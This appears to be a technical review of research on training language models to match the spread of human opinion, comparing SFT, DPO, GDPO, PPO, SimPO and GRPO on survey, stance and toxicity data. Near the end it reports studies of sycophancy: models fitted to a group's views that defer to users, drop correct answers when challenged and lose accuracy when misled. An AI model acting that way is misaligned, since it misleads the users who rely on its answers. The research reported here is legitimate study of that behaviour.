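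This removes the conflict between the labels. When the stated opinion is "very bad job", the reply that criticises the EU is always the chosen one, whoever is answering the survey. Margins for both majority and minority opinions rose under GDPO, as expected when the only task is to match a text to a stated opinion.

Yao and colleagues also trained models with each loss on its own. The supervised loss greatly narrowed the distance from the survey, while the conditional DPO loss did little. GDPO therefore restores the spread of opinion through supervised training.

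The DPO part may still improve the text. An AI judge checked whether each reply expressed the opinion indicated by its token. For the American questions, 47% of Pythia's replies did so after SFT, 47% after DPO and 58% after GDPO. Across both models and all three countries, GDPO's rate ranged from 47% to 63%. Because many replies did not express the indicated opinion, the distribution of opinions in the texts may not match the survey even when the tokens do.

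A second experiment used Amazon reviews of 692 films, with each review's star rating as the opinion. GDPO again came closest to the real distribution of ratings for both models, ahead of SFT and DPO, and its reviews matched their ratings most often.

The pairs had a different bias here. Each review served as a chosen reply, and the researchers picked the rejected reply at random from reviews of the same film with a different rating, so common ratings often appeared on both sides. For one documentary, 53% of reviews gave five stars and 6% gave three. Five-star reviews were about nine times as common, but they would be the chosen reply in only about two-thirds of the pairs containing both ratings. Although the pairs understate the lead, DPO's best model with β at 0.1 would still multiply the reference model's odds of five stars over three by about 1,000.

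### Datasets without stated opinions

Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each country. GDPO needs data that identifies each reply's opinion, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites as a drawback. The paper describes a follow-up that replaces the opinion tokens with steering tokens and the DPO term with another preference loss.

Yao and colleagues suggest inferring the opinions instead. They had GPT-4o write down the beliefs behind the choices in 300 examples from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 reduced these to 23 statements, such as "Do not promote illegal, harmful, or unethical activities." An annotator who picks the more harmful answer counts as disagreeing with that statement. Counting agreement across all the pairs that share a statement would give an estimated distribution of opinions. But someone who picked the harmful answer by mistake would also count as disagreeing,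 so labelling errors would appear in the distribution as minority views.

### Supervised training on survey shares

Supervised training can match opinion shares without any preference pairs. If people choose option y with probability p(y), the loss on a question is

−sum over y of p(y) · log π(y)

which is lowest when π(y) = p(y). For a 60–40 split, the loss is 0.67 if the model also splits 60–40, and 1.58 if it gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. The loss has no β to amplify the majority, and no reference model to pull the answer away from the survey.

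The training data need not contain the exact share of people who gave each answer. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained on single answers from individual respondents to three large surveys. They measured diversity by the chance that two answers to the same question agree, and divided the model's figure by the human one. Three of their four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers agreed more often than people's did. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on small datasets could make the ratio worse, and one model's rose from near 1 to 2.2 before it recovered.

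This score measures how varied the answers are, but not whether they are right. It would still be perfect for a model that turned an 80–20 split into 20–80. Skobelev and colleagues also checked the diversity result against new respondents but not against new questions, which matter more for a model that people can ask anything.

### Do the shares carry over to new questions?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this, mostly on models newer than GPT-2 and Pythia, and often larger. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to predict the share of respondents who chose each option in 1,506 Pew Research Center questions, with 15% of the questions held out for testing. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*,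 trained seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on national results from the World Values Survey. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on answers to 3,229 questions, broken down by 22 American groups.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained on more varied data, from over 40 sources including opinions, poems and random numbers. Each training sequence describes a source and then lists several of its outputs in random order, and the loss applies only to the outputs. They kept GlobalOpinionQA out of the training data for use as a test.

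For new questions, the table shows the distance from people's answers. The studies used different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row, except that the two rows for Cao and colleagues can also be compared with each other.

| Study | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.42 | 0.22 |
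| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Suh and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, pretrained | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, pretrained | 0.094 | 0.077 |

Supervised training helped on new questions in every case, but the gain depended heavily on the starting model. Instruction tuning had already moved the answers of Cao and colleagues' Llama further from those of humans, and much of the improvement only restored what the pretrained model could do. In Sorensen and colleagues' test, the ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma had a distance of 0.270 from human answers, nearly three times that of its pretrained version.

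Training on more questions may help a model improve on its pretrained version. Cao and colleagues trained on about 150 questions and barely improved on the pretrained Llama, while Suh and colleagues trained on over 20 times as many and cut the distance by a third. The distance for their 70-billion-parameter model was still well above 0.031, the distance between two samples of respondents. From the trend in their results, they estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model would need 25 times more data to reach 0.07.

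Models generalise more easily to new populations than to new questions. When Cao and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Llama familiar questions about African countries it had not trained on, the distance fell from 0.35 to 0.12. But about four-fifths of the average improvement remained when they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, so the model had mostly learned how people in general spread their answers, and only partly how countries differ. Suh and colleagues found more sensitivity to the group in the prompt. Their model's errors grew as the education level in the prompt moved further from that of the people whose answers it was meant to match, even for levels missing from the training data.

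When Jo trained on one topic and tested on another, results improved for nearly every combination. Training on the related topics of politics or COVID-19 brought some of the largest gains on questions about trust in institutions.

The match may not extend to ordinary conversation, though. After the Pew training, Jo sampled 100 replies to each of eight open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no difference from the original model. The training had changed the model's multiple-choice answers, but apparently not its written replies. It also lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge test. A model trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud* did better on that test, but its jokes often lacked punchlines.

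### When supervised training narrows opinion

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model through ordinary post-training and measured the ratio of the standard deviation of its survey answers to that of real people's answers. The pretrained model's answers were too varied, with a ratio of 1.22. Supervised instruction tuning reduced the ratio to 0.59, and the DPO stage that followed raised it slightly, to 0.64. Supervised tuning copies the frequencies in its examples, and instruction data is a collection of good replies rather than a sample of public opinion, so there is no reason to expect the tuned model to match a survey.

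Ziaei also trained models on the World Values Survey and tested them on six new questions in twelve countries. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words. The DPO pairs contrasted people from different backgrounds who had answered the same question differently. The results for Qwen 3.5 9B were:

| Training | Exact answers | Distance from human answers | Spread (1 is human) |
|---|---|---|---|
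| None on the survey | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| SFT | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| GRPO, rewarding popular answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

DPO came closer to the human distributions than SFT did, although it narrowed the spread more. The labels conflict less here than in Yao and colleagues' experiment, because the prompt specifies who is answering. The comparison may be unfair to SFT. Ziaei recorded only each model's most likely answer, so a model that had correctly learned a 60–40 split for every respondent would still have given the majority's answer each time. Random sampling hardly changed the DPO models' spread, but Ziaei did not test it on the SFT model.

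GRPO's reward for each answer was the share of people in that country who gave it. This reward trains the model to drop the minority's answer rather than to match the survey's proportions. On a question that splits people 60–40, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that splits its answers 60–40 gets 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52.

DPO can reduce the spread of answers much more for some countries than for others. A 70-billion-parameter model that Ziaei trained on the survey with DPO kept 87% of the spread in human answers for Britain but 11% for Nigeria. DPO can still learn a group's most common opinion. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), it made models match every group's most common answers better and distinguished groups more clearly than SFT did, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened.

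### What supervised training cannot supply

To train for proportional output, a developer needs to know the share of people who hold each view or have answers from a representative sample. Surveys provide both, but only for the questions they include, and preference datasets usually provide neither. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* tries to infer the shares from pairwise comparisons, without information about groups. Since different populations can produce the same comparisons, its method must select one of the distributions that fit them.

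SFT also makes no use of rejected answers. Suppose two replies argue for closing the main street to cars and one of them invents a statistic. Residents and shopkeepers might both reject that one, and a preference pair would record their judgment. SFT would train only on the better reply, with no signal about what was wrong with the other. GDPO's division of labour therefore makes sense, because people who disagree about the street can still agree on which text makes a given case well.

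A model that matches opinion well may be a poor assistant. Sorensen and colleagues found that their models did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests with a single correct answer. They suggest that giving the best single reply and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each.

Proportional output can be the wrong aim for advice. One of Ziaei's test questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The trained 70-billion-parameter model answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents, while the average among real Kenyan respondents was 3.44. The model's answer is the right advice even though it is wrong as a forecast of the survey. A chatbot that matched the Kenyan answers would sometimes tell its users that the violence can be justified.

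## Training a stance on immigration and abortion

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can unintentionally shape a model's answers to disputed questions. Developers use instruction data to teach a model to follow requests, but some of the example replies touch on immigration or abortion, and the model also learns the attitudes they express. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's stance comes from SFT and how much from the preference training that follows. They trained Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion using SFT, then PPO, DPO or the related method SimPO, and tested them at intervals during training.

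### How they scored a stance

The test questions come from PRISM, whose annotators, from 75 countries, wrote 8,100 prompts touching on values. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn the prompts into questions, grouped the questions by meaning into 22 clusters, and kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ. These include immigration, abortion, climate change, the death penalty and religion. They removed questions that did not involve values, then drew 50 at random from each topic. They call the resulting 550 questions V-PRISM.

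Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the average of these estimates gave the model's stance. The score measures support for the topic, not agreement with the question, so answering "no" to a question about stopping immigration counts as support for immigration. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

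"Neutral" covers both refusing to take sides and carefully explaining each side's arguments, so the score can't show whether people on both sides would accept an answer as fair.

### What SFT changed

Bhatia and colleagues compared two SFT datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which often answered such questions by saying it had no personal opinions. Alpaca contains instructions and replies written by an earlier OpenAI model. The table shows how much each stance changed during SFT for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. A figure of +0.38 means a rise of 38 percentage points, not a final level of 38%.

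| Topic | SFT data | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | WildChat | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 |
| Immigration | Alpaca | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Abortion | WildChat | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 |
| Abortion | Alpaca | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |

The shifts match the training data. Among the training examples closest in meaning to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca and differs in other ways, but one would expect SFT to produce this match. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen shifted similarly on immigration, with neutrality rising by 0.36 after training on WildChat and by 0.05 after training on Alpaca.

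On almost every topic, the Llama model trained on WildChat was already close to its most extreme stance by about 9% of the way through SFT, roughly when Bhatia and colleagues saved their first checkpoint.

### Ordinary preference data

The next stage used 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback or the same number from HH-RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues report "minimal to no value drift" from either dataset. With UltraFeedback, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10. PPO raised support by 0.11 and SimPO by 0.18.

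"Minimal" fairly describes DPO's effect but understates some of the others. SimPO's effect of 0.18 is slightly larger than the 0.15 rise in Llama's support from SFT on Alpaca, and SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27.

Bhatia and colleagues' explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers rarely take different sides. When they estimated the stances in both datasets, chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same distribution. That alone would not prove the explanation, because the distributions would also match if half the annotators always chose the answer in favour of immigration and half always chose the one against it, even though every pair would be contested. But the researchers also describe most individual pairs as differing mainly in verbosity, tone or writing style. This fits Zhang and colleagues' reading of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where length was the most common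 cause of disputes.

### Pairs that take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues built their own pairs to see what preference training does when the answers clearly differ. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two replies to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting reply as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing reply in the other.

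Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which *SimPO* (2024) introduced, does without a reference model. It gives an answer the reward

(β / length) · log π(y)

and minimises

−log σ( reward of preferred − reward of rejected − γ )

With no reference model, β only scales the reward instead of weighting a penalty. The margin γ increases the gap needed between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers to reach a given loss. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), this reward ranks answers in the same order as the model's likelihood of generating them, while DPO's implicit reward often does not.

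The next table shows how much the stance favoured by the labels rose or fell, for models that began with SFT on WildChat.

| Model and topic | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3B, immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3B, abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Llama 3B, abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
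| Qwen 4B, immigration | Support | −0.04 | +0.56 | +0.07 |
| Qwen 4B, immigration | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 4B, abortion | Support | 0.00 | +0.85 | +0.28 |
| Qwen 4B, abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.62 | −0.01 |

DPO raised Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 with these synthetic pairs, compared with 0.02 with more than six times as many pairs from UltraFeedback. The contrast between the answers probably explains much of the difference. The concentration of relevant pairs may also have contributed, since every synthetic pair concerned one of the 11 topics, whereas UltraFeedback covers all kinds of requests.

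Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the stance set by SFT, that SimPO shifts it modestly, and that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but moves it only partway to the opposite one. Their tables support this account of DPO better for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen's favoured stance rose more in the supporting run than in the opposing run on nine of the 11 topics, but Llama's did so on only five. For Llama on immigration, the two rises were 0.53 and 0.46. (The paper's text calls the second figure a level of support, but the table shows that it is a rise in opposition.)

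Before DPO, Llama barely leaned either way on abortion. Neutrality fell by 0.86 in one run and 0.85 in the other, so it must have started at 0.86 or higher. DPO moved the model almost all the way to whichever side the labels favoured.

### Why DPO moved furthest

Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the preferred answer a fairly high probability. But the loss itself does not give such pairs more weight, because a pair's weight depends on the gap in implicit reward, which is zero for every pair when training starts. A simpler explanation for the partial shifts is that the effect of the same change in odds depends on a stance's starting share. Multiplying a stance's odds by 10 raises its share from 50% to 91%, but from 5% to only 34%.

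SimPO's effect was even more lopsided than DPO's. It raised Llama's support for abortion by 0.43 when the labels favoured support, but left opposition unchanged when they favoured opposition. SimPO's loss contains no reference model, so a penalty for moving away from the reference cannot explain this imbalance. The model's initial leanings can affect the result without such a penalty.

The paper's account of β is also doubtful. Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger β limits shifts under PPO, as usual, but allows larger ones under DPO. They say that a test of several values confirmed the DPO result. However, a larger β should restrain DPO too, since an implied preference of 95% needs a log-ratio gap of 29 when β is 0.1 and only 6 when β is 0.5.

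Unfinished training could in principle produce the reverse pattern. Early in training, the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to β, so a larger β would make plain gradient descent take larger steps. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this effect by rescaling each step. The claim therefore needs an independent test before a developer raises β to change a model's stance or lowers it to preserve one.

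### Was PPO still because of its settings?

PPO had a weaker KL penalty than DPO in these runs, with a weight of 0.05 against 0.1, which casts doubt on the penalty as the explanation for PPO's small shifts. A penalty that weak would not keep the model close to the reference model if training came near its optimum. There, a one-point lead in the reward model's score would multiply the reference model's odds of producing the higher-scoring response rather than the other by about 485 million.

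The learning rates differed much more, with DPO's 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on each method, so the comparison shows how the methods behave at customary settings, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the learning rate. To do that, they would need to vary the learning rates or compare models that had moved equally far from the reference model.

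PPO's results on other data also suggest that the model's stance was still shifting when training ended. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 with UltraFeedback, but by only 0.05 with the synthetic pairs designed to raise it. Three passes through UltraFeedback involve about six times as many updates as training on the synthetic pairs.

The starting model also affects how far PPO can shift a stance, because PPO learns only from replies that the model writes itself. A model that nearly always declines to take sides on abortion gives PPO few one-sided replies to reinforce, whereas DPO's training pairs supply them. Models that began with SFT on Alpaca took sides more often. When the labels favoured opposition, PPO raised these models' opposition on immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 under DPO, and it produced the larger rise on eight of the 11 topics.

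The paper's tables list identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so one set of those figures is probably a copying error. Unless both sets are wrong, PPO can still change a model's stance substantially, and the stability of the WildChat models' stances is not a general property of the algorithm.

Bhatia and colleagues' explanation for SimPO's modest shifts has a similar problem. They attribute the shifts to the margin, γ, and say that the training signal fades quickly once the gap exceeds it. But γ shifts the loss without cutting it off. With γ at 0.5, as in these runs, the signal from a pair is 62% of its maximum when the gap is zero and still 50% when the gap reaches γ. Changing γ also made little difference in their tests. In the table, Llama's support on immigration peaks only at the end of SimPO training, although they write that it peaked about a third of the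 way through. A low learning rate would explain such a slow, unfinished shift better than the margin would.

### Labels that all point one way

The data in each of these runs contained no disagreement, as if one side of a dispute had labelled all of it. The results therefore show how far each method moves a model, but not how it handles disagreement.

Mixed labels would slow DPO and limit how far it separates the two stances. If 60% of the labels on otherwise identical pairs favoured one stance, the initial gradient would be a fifth as strong as with unanimous labels. The gap in log-probability between the stances would also settle at a finite value instead of growing without limit. Bhatia and colleagues could have tested this by reversing 40% of the labels in their synthetic data, which would also have shown whether PPO and SimPO respond to a split in the same way.

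### Evidence from Gemini and Olmo

There is some evidence that SFT also sets much of the behaviour of large commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only Gemini's SFT after pretraining with the production versions, which had also gone through every later stage. The two versions of each model scored similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe replies, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task.

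These models are much larger than the ones Bhatia and colleagues used, and they come from a production pipeline. But none of the tests measured political stance, and the researchers warn against assuming that the result will hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

The results for Olmo 3 are different. *Value Drifts* did not follow a released model through its full training, but *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* did so for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and found that values changed most during SFT and DPO. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, report that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They could predict many of the changes from the DPO data without training a model on it, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes. Preference pairs can therefore push values in a consistent direction even if their makers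 chose them for other reasons.

### Choosing the SFT data

For a developer using ordinary preference data, the choice of SFT examples on disputed topics may matter more than the choice between DPO and RLHF. Llama's change in neutrality differed between WildChat and Alpaca by 0.37 on immigration and 0.63 on abortion. With UltraFeedback, the changes under DPO and PPO differed by at most 0.19 for any stance on the three topics reported. The choice of algorithm matters more if the preference pairs consistently take one side. On abortion, DPO and PPO differed by 0.89 when the labels favoured opposition.

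It makes sense to check how the SFT examples treat a disputed topic before choosing a preference method, and whether the preferred answers lean one way. Deleting the unwanted examples may not be enough, since Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering SFT data to remove a trait often works surprisingly poorly. Adding replies that treat both sides fairly might work better, but neither that paper nor *Value Drifts* tests this on political questions.

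## Ratings from 1,095 people in two countries

DPO can still produce good results when raters often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on ratings from people in the United States and Germany. DPO reduced toxic language most when the training data kept every rater's score, and it was far better than GRPO at improving two qualities at once.

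### What people rated

The prompts were about gender and came from existing tests for bias and harmful replies. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions such as to focus on empathy or answer as a believer in patriarchy. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, across 1,761 answers.

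Each answer had about three raters, and in 85.3% of cases they did not all choose the same point on the scale. That is a broad definition of disagreement. Suppose three people independently rate whether an answer is toxic, each with a 50% chance of choosing "agree", a 25% chance of "neutral" and a 25% chance of "strongly agree". Their ratings will differ 84% of the time, although none of them ever denies that the answer is toxic. The 85.3% is therefore not comparable with the 39% of disputed pairs in MultiPref, where a pair counted as disputed only if people favoured different answers.

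Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. (Ali and colleagues describe the ratings as 18% lower and 44% higher, but the figures are changes in odds.) Agreement about toxicity within each group was still only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so group membership leaves much of the disagreement unexplained.

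### From ratings to preference pairs

DPO needs preference pairs, but the participants rated answers one at a time. Ali and colleagues treated the better-rated answer as preferred and the worse-rated one as rejected. They do not report how many pairs this produced or exactly how they matched the answers. Since each participant saw five random answers out of 1,761, few can have rated two answers to the same prompt. Even if every prompt had five answers in the pool, only about one participant in 44 would have done so. Most pairs must therefore compare ratings from two different people, and some conflicts between labels may only reflect how strictly each person uses the scale.

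They built five versions of the toxicity data, each with a different treatment of disagreement. Suppose three people rate answer A's toxicity at 2, 2 and 5, where 5 is the most toxic, and three others rate answer B's at 3, 3 and 1. The table shows what each treatment does with these ratings and how much DPO training on the real data reduced toxicity. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1, and the figures pool the change across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

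| Treatment of disagreement | Result for A and B | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5 of 9 comparisons favour B | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | B wins, with 2 against 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | A wins, with 2 against 3 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater per answer | Depends on the rater | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | Neither answer remains | 0.039 |

In the example, one person found A extremely toxic. That rating has no effect under majority vote, but averaging lets it change the result. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

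### How much was due to the amount of data?

The five datasets differed in size. The one that kept every rating had 5,475, while those made by averaging, voting or choosing one rater had a single rating for each of the 1,761 answers. If raters agreed about toxicity as often as they did overall, only about 260 answers were unanimous. Full consensus keeps a pair only if raters were unanimous on both answers, which would happen about 2% of the time if agreement on one answer were unrelated to agreement on the other. Full consensus may therefore have done poorly more because it had too little data than because of the answers people agreed on.

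Averaging, majority vote and using one rater are easier to compare, because all three start with one rating for each of the same answers. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority vote did. But with so few raters, the result of the majority vote was often nearly random. When two raters differed, or three gave three different ratings, there was no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke the tie at random. This would explain why voting did little better than using one rater. Voting might do better with ten raters per answer.

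The amount of data could also explain the result on rating scales. With all ratings kept, the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a two-point version by 0.198. A preference pair records only which answer was rated higher, so under DPO a finer scale can help only by separating answers that would otherwise tie. The two-point version also left out every neutral rating.

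To separate the effect of annotator agreement from that of dataset size, researchers need to compare filtered data with random samples of the same size, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of sexism detection. They found that pairs chosen for reliability were no better than random ones for GPT-4o, and the same was true for small Llama and Qwen models and for a second dataset. With only 554 pairs, the Llama model did worse when trained on unanimous examples than on random ones (F1 scores of 0.512 and 0.543), while the Qwen model showed no significant difference.

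However, when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on the 665 posts that had split the annotators three to three, its F1 score fell from 0.724 to 0.653. A majority label is meaningless for such a post. The best argument for keeping disputed examples is that they make the dataset larger and more typical of the task.

Filtering makes more sense when it removes careless work. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a study of preference labels from ordinary chatbot users, warns that a lenient filter lets in poor labels, while a strict one can leave too little data for DPO. The study's filter helped when one answer came from a much larger model than the other, but made almost no difference when the same model wrote both. Attentive users are harder to identify when the answers are similar in quality.

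### DPO against GRPO

Ali and colleagues then trained models to reduce toxicity and increase emotional awareness together. For DPO, they pooled the pairs for both qualities. The results, again across seven models, were:

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, toxicity pairs only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional-awareness pairs only | −0.146 | +0.083 |
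| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO's effect was eight times as large as GRPO's on toxicity and nearly three times as large on emotional awareness. However, when DPO combined the two aims, its toxicity reduction was about a third smaller than with toxicity pairs alone, and the gain in emotional awareness was not significantly larger. Conflicts between the two sets of pairs may partly explain this, since 20.8% of the answers that people considered emotionally aware were also rated as toxic.

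A more serious problem with the GRPO comparison is that Ali and colleagues do not explain where the ratings for new answers came from. GRPO needs a score for every answer the model writes during training. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that a reward model or an automatic checker normally supplies this score, and that GRPO subtracts the average score of the answers to the same prompt. Ali and colleagues instead convert human ratings into fixed rewards. An answer gets 1 if someone strongly disagrees that it is toxic, and the other four ratings give 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. But the participants had rated only the original answers.

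If the training code reused the stored rating for each prompt, every new answer to that prompt would earn the same reward. Subtracting the average reward would then leave zero, and the model would learn nothing from the ratings. Whether or not this happened, GRPO seems to have changed the models very little. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, every GRPO model scored within 0.2 percentage points of the original model, a net difference of at most two answers. The scores of DPO models trained on both qualities changed by up to 2.2 points. A low learning rate could also explain why GRPO changed the models so little, and the paper reports no tuning of GRPO's settings.

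In principle, a reward based on ratings should handle disagreement better than pairs do, because it keeps the strength of each rating. This experiment is too weak to show whether GRPO can deliver that advantage, but it does show that DPO worked without much effort, which matters to a small team. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a language model for statistics, also reports a switch from GRPO to DPO after GRPO proved unstable and complex. However, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports gains from a personalised form of GRPO on data with varied preferences, so GRPO can learn from such data, at least in that form.

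### Why these results fit the theory

Most people want answers to be less toxic, even if they disagree about how toxic a given answer is. Suppose one answer really is milder than another, but only 70% of the comparisons between their ratings show this. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to give either answer, DPO turns those odds of 7 to 3 into odds of about 4,800 to 1 that the model gives the milder one. For toxicity, this mostly removes error, whereas on the question of closing the main street it would all but remove the view of 30% of residents. More ratings also help because they give a more accurate estimate of which answer people find milder.

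A lower toxicity score is weak evidence that training represented the people who disagreed. GPT-4o-mini gave the scores, and Ali and colleagues checked it against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. They did not ask the original participants whether they liked the new answers. Someone who had found a blunt answer acceptable may have preferred it to the gentler one that replaced it. The models also gave only their most likely answer to each prompt, so the test could not show whether training had preserved a range of views.

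*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority voting is a major source of demographic discrimination because it discards the judgments of smaller groups. The toxicity results fit this argument, but a fair test would need to measure how satisfied those groups were.

### Training a model for one group

Ali and colleagues also used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than those trained on Black participants'.

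Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, but higher ratings alone cannot explain the lower scores, because adding one point to all of a group's ratings leaves the pairs unchanged. Either the group ranked some answers differently, or the difference came from chance or from how the researchers built the pairs. GPT-4o-mini also judged every model by the same idea of emotional awareness, which may have been closer to one group's idea than another's. It would be fairer to judge each model by its own group's preferences.

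*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* does so with answers to Pew surveys. The researchers formed 13 overlapping groups by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status, and fitted four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to each group by prompting, SFT and DPO. A larger model rewrote the survey questions as user messages and wrote replies arguing for each option. In every preference pair, the preferred reply gave the group's most common answer and the rejected reply gave a different one. Groups in the same category, such as Democrats and Republicans, had the same questions and number of pairs.

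The original models favoured the group's most common answer on about 40% of 265 new questions. The figure was 41% with prompting, 45% after SFT and 47% after DPO. DPO gained more than SFT in 83% of the 52 combinations of model and group. Prompting was a weak baseline because the prompt identified the user's group but didn't instruct the model to answer as a member of it.

DPO learned some of the differences between groups, as well as answers popular with everyone. On questions where the most common answer differed between groups in a category, DPO raised the rate at which the model chose the target group's answer from 29.1% to 40.6%, while the rate for another group's answer fell to 28.0%. After SFT, the two rates were 37.7% and 30.3%. DPO also trained on the rejected replies, which SFT does not use. The test may have favoured DPO too, because the researchers compared how likely each model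 was to write the prepared replies, which is close to what the DPO loss trains.

The same amount of data helped some groups more than others. Across the four models, DPO raised the match by an average of 12.9 percentage points for Democrats and 6.8 for Republicans, and by 9.2 points for women and 2.8 for men.

### Side effects

Training on a group's opinions might also make a model agree with people too readily. The researchers tested this with factual questions on which the user pushed the model towards a mistake, and with Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Another language model rated the replies to the posts from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over all groups and models.

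| Measure | Prompting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a mistake | 4.1 points | 7.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Questions where the model drops a correct answer after a challenge | 13.0% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Emotional support for the author | 2.79 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| Indirectness | 3.29 | 1.93 | 3.33 |
| Acceptance of the author's account | 4.45 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

SFT changed the models' manner most. All 52 SFT models became more direct, most gave the author less emotional support, and nearly all became more accepting of the author's account. Being more direct is not necessarily a fault, but SFT models also lost the most accuracy when users were misleading.

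The training replies probably explain the change in directness. The larger model was instructed to argue for one view without hedging, and SFT reproduced that style along with the opinion. In DPO, the preferred and rejected replies both had that style, so comparing them did little to reinforce it. SFT's learning rate was also twice DPO's.

DPO still had side effects that depended on the group. Models fitted to Democrats gave Reddit posters more emotional support (an average score of 2.93) than models fitted to Republicans (2.66). Almost none of the posts gave a clue to the poster's politics. When challenged, the models fitted to Democrats dropped correct answers on 10% of questions, and those fitted to Republicans did so on 13%. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between groups could be due to chance.

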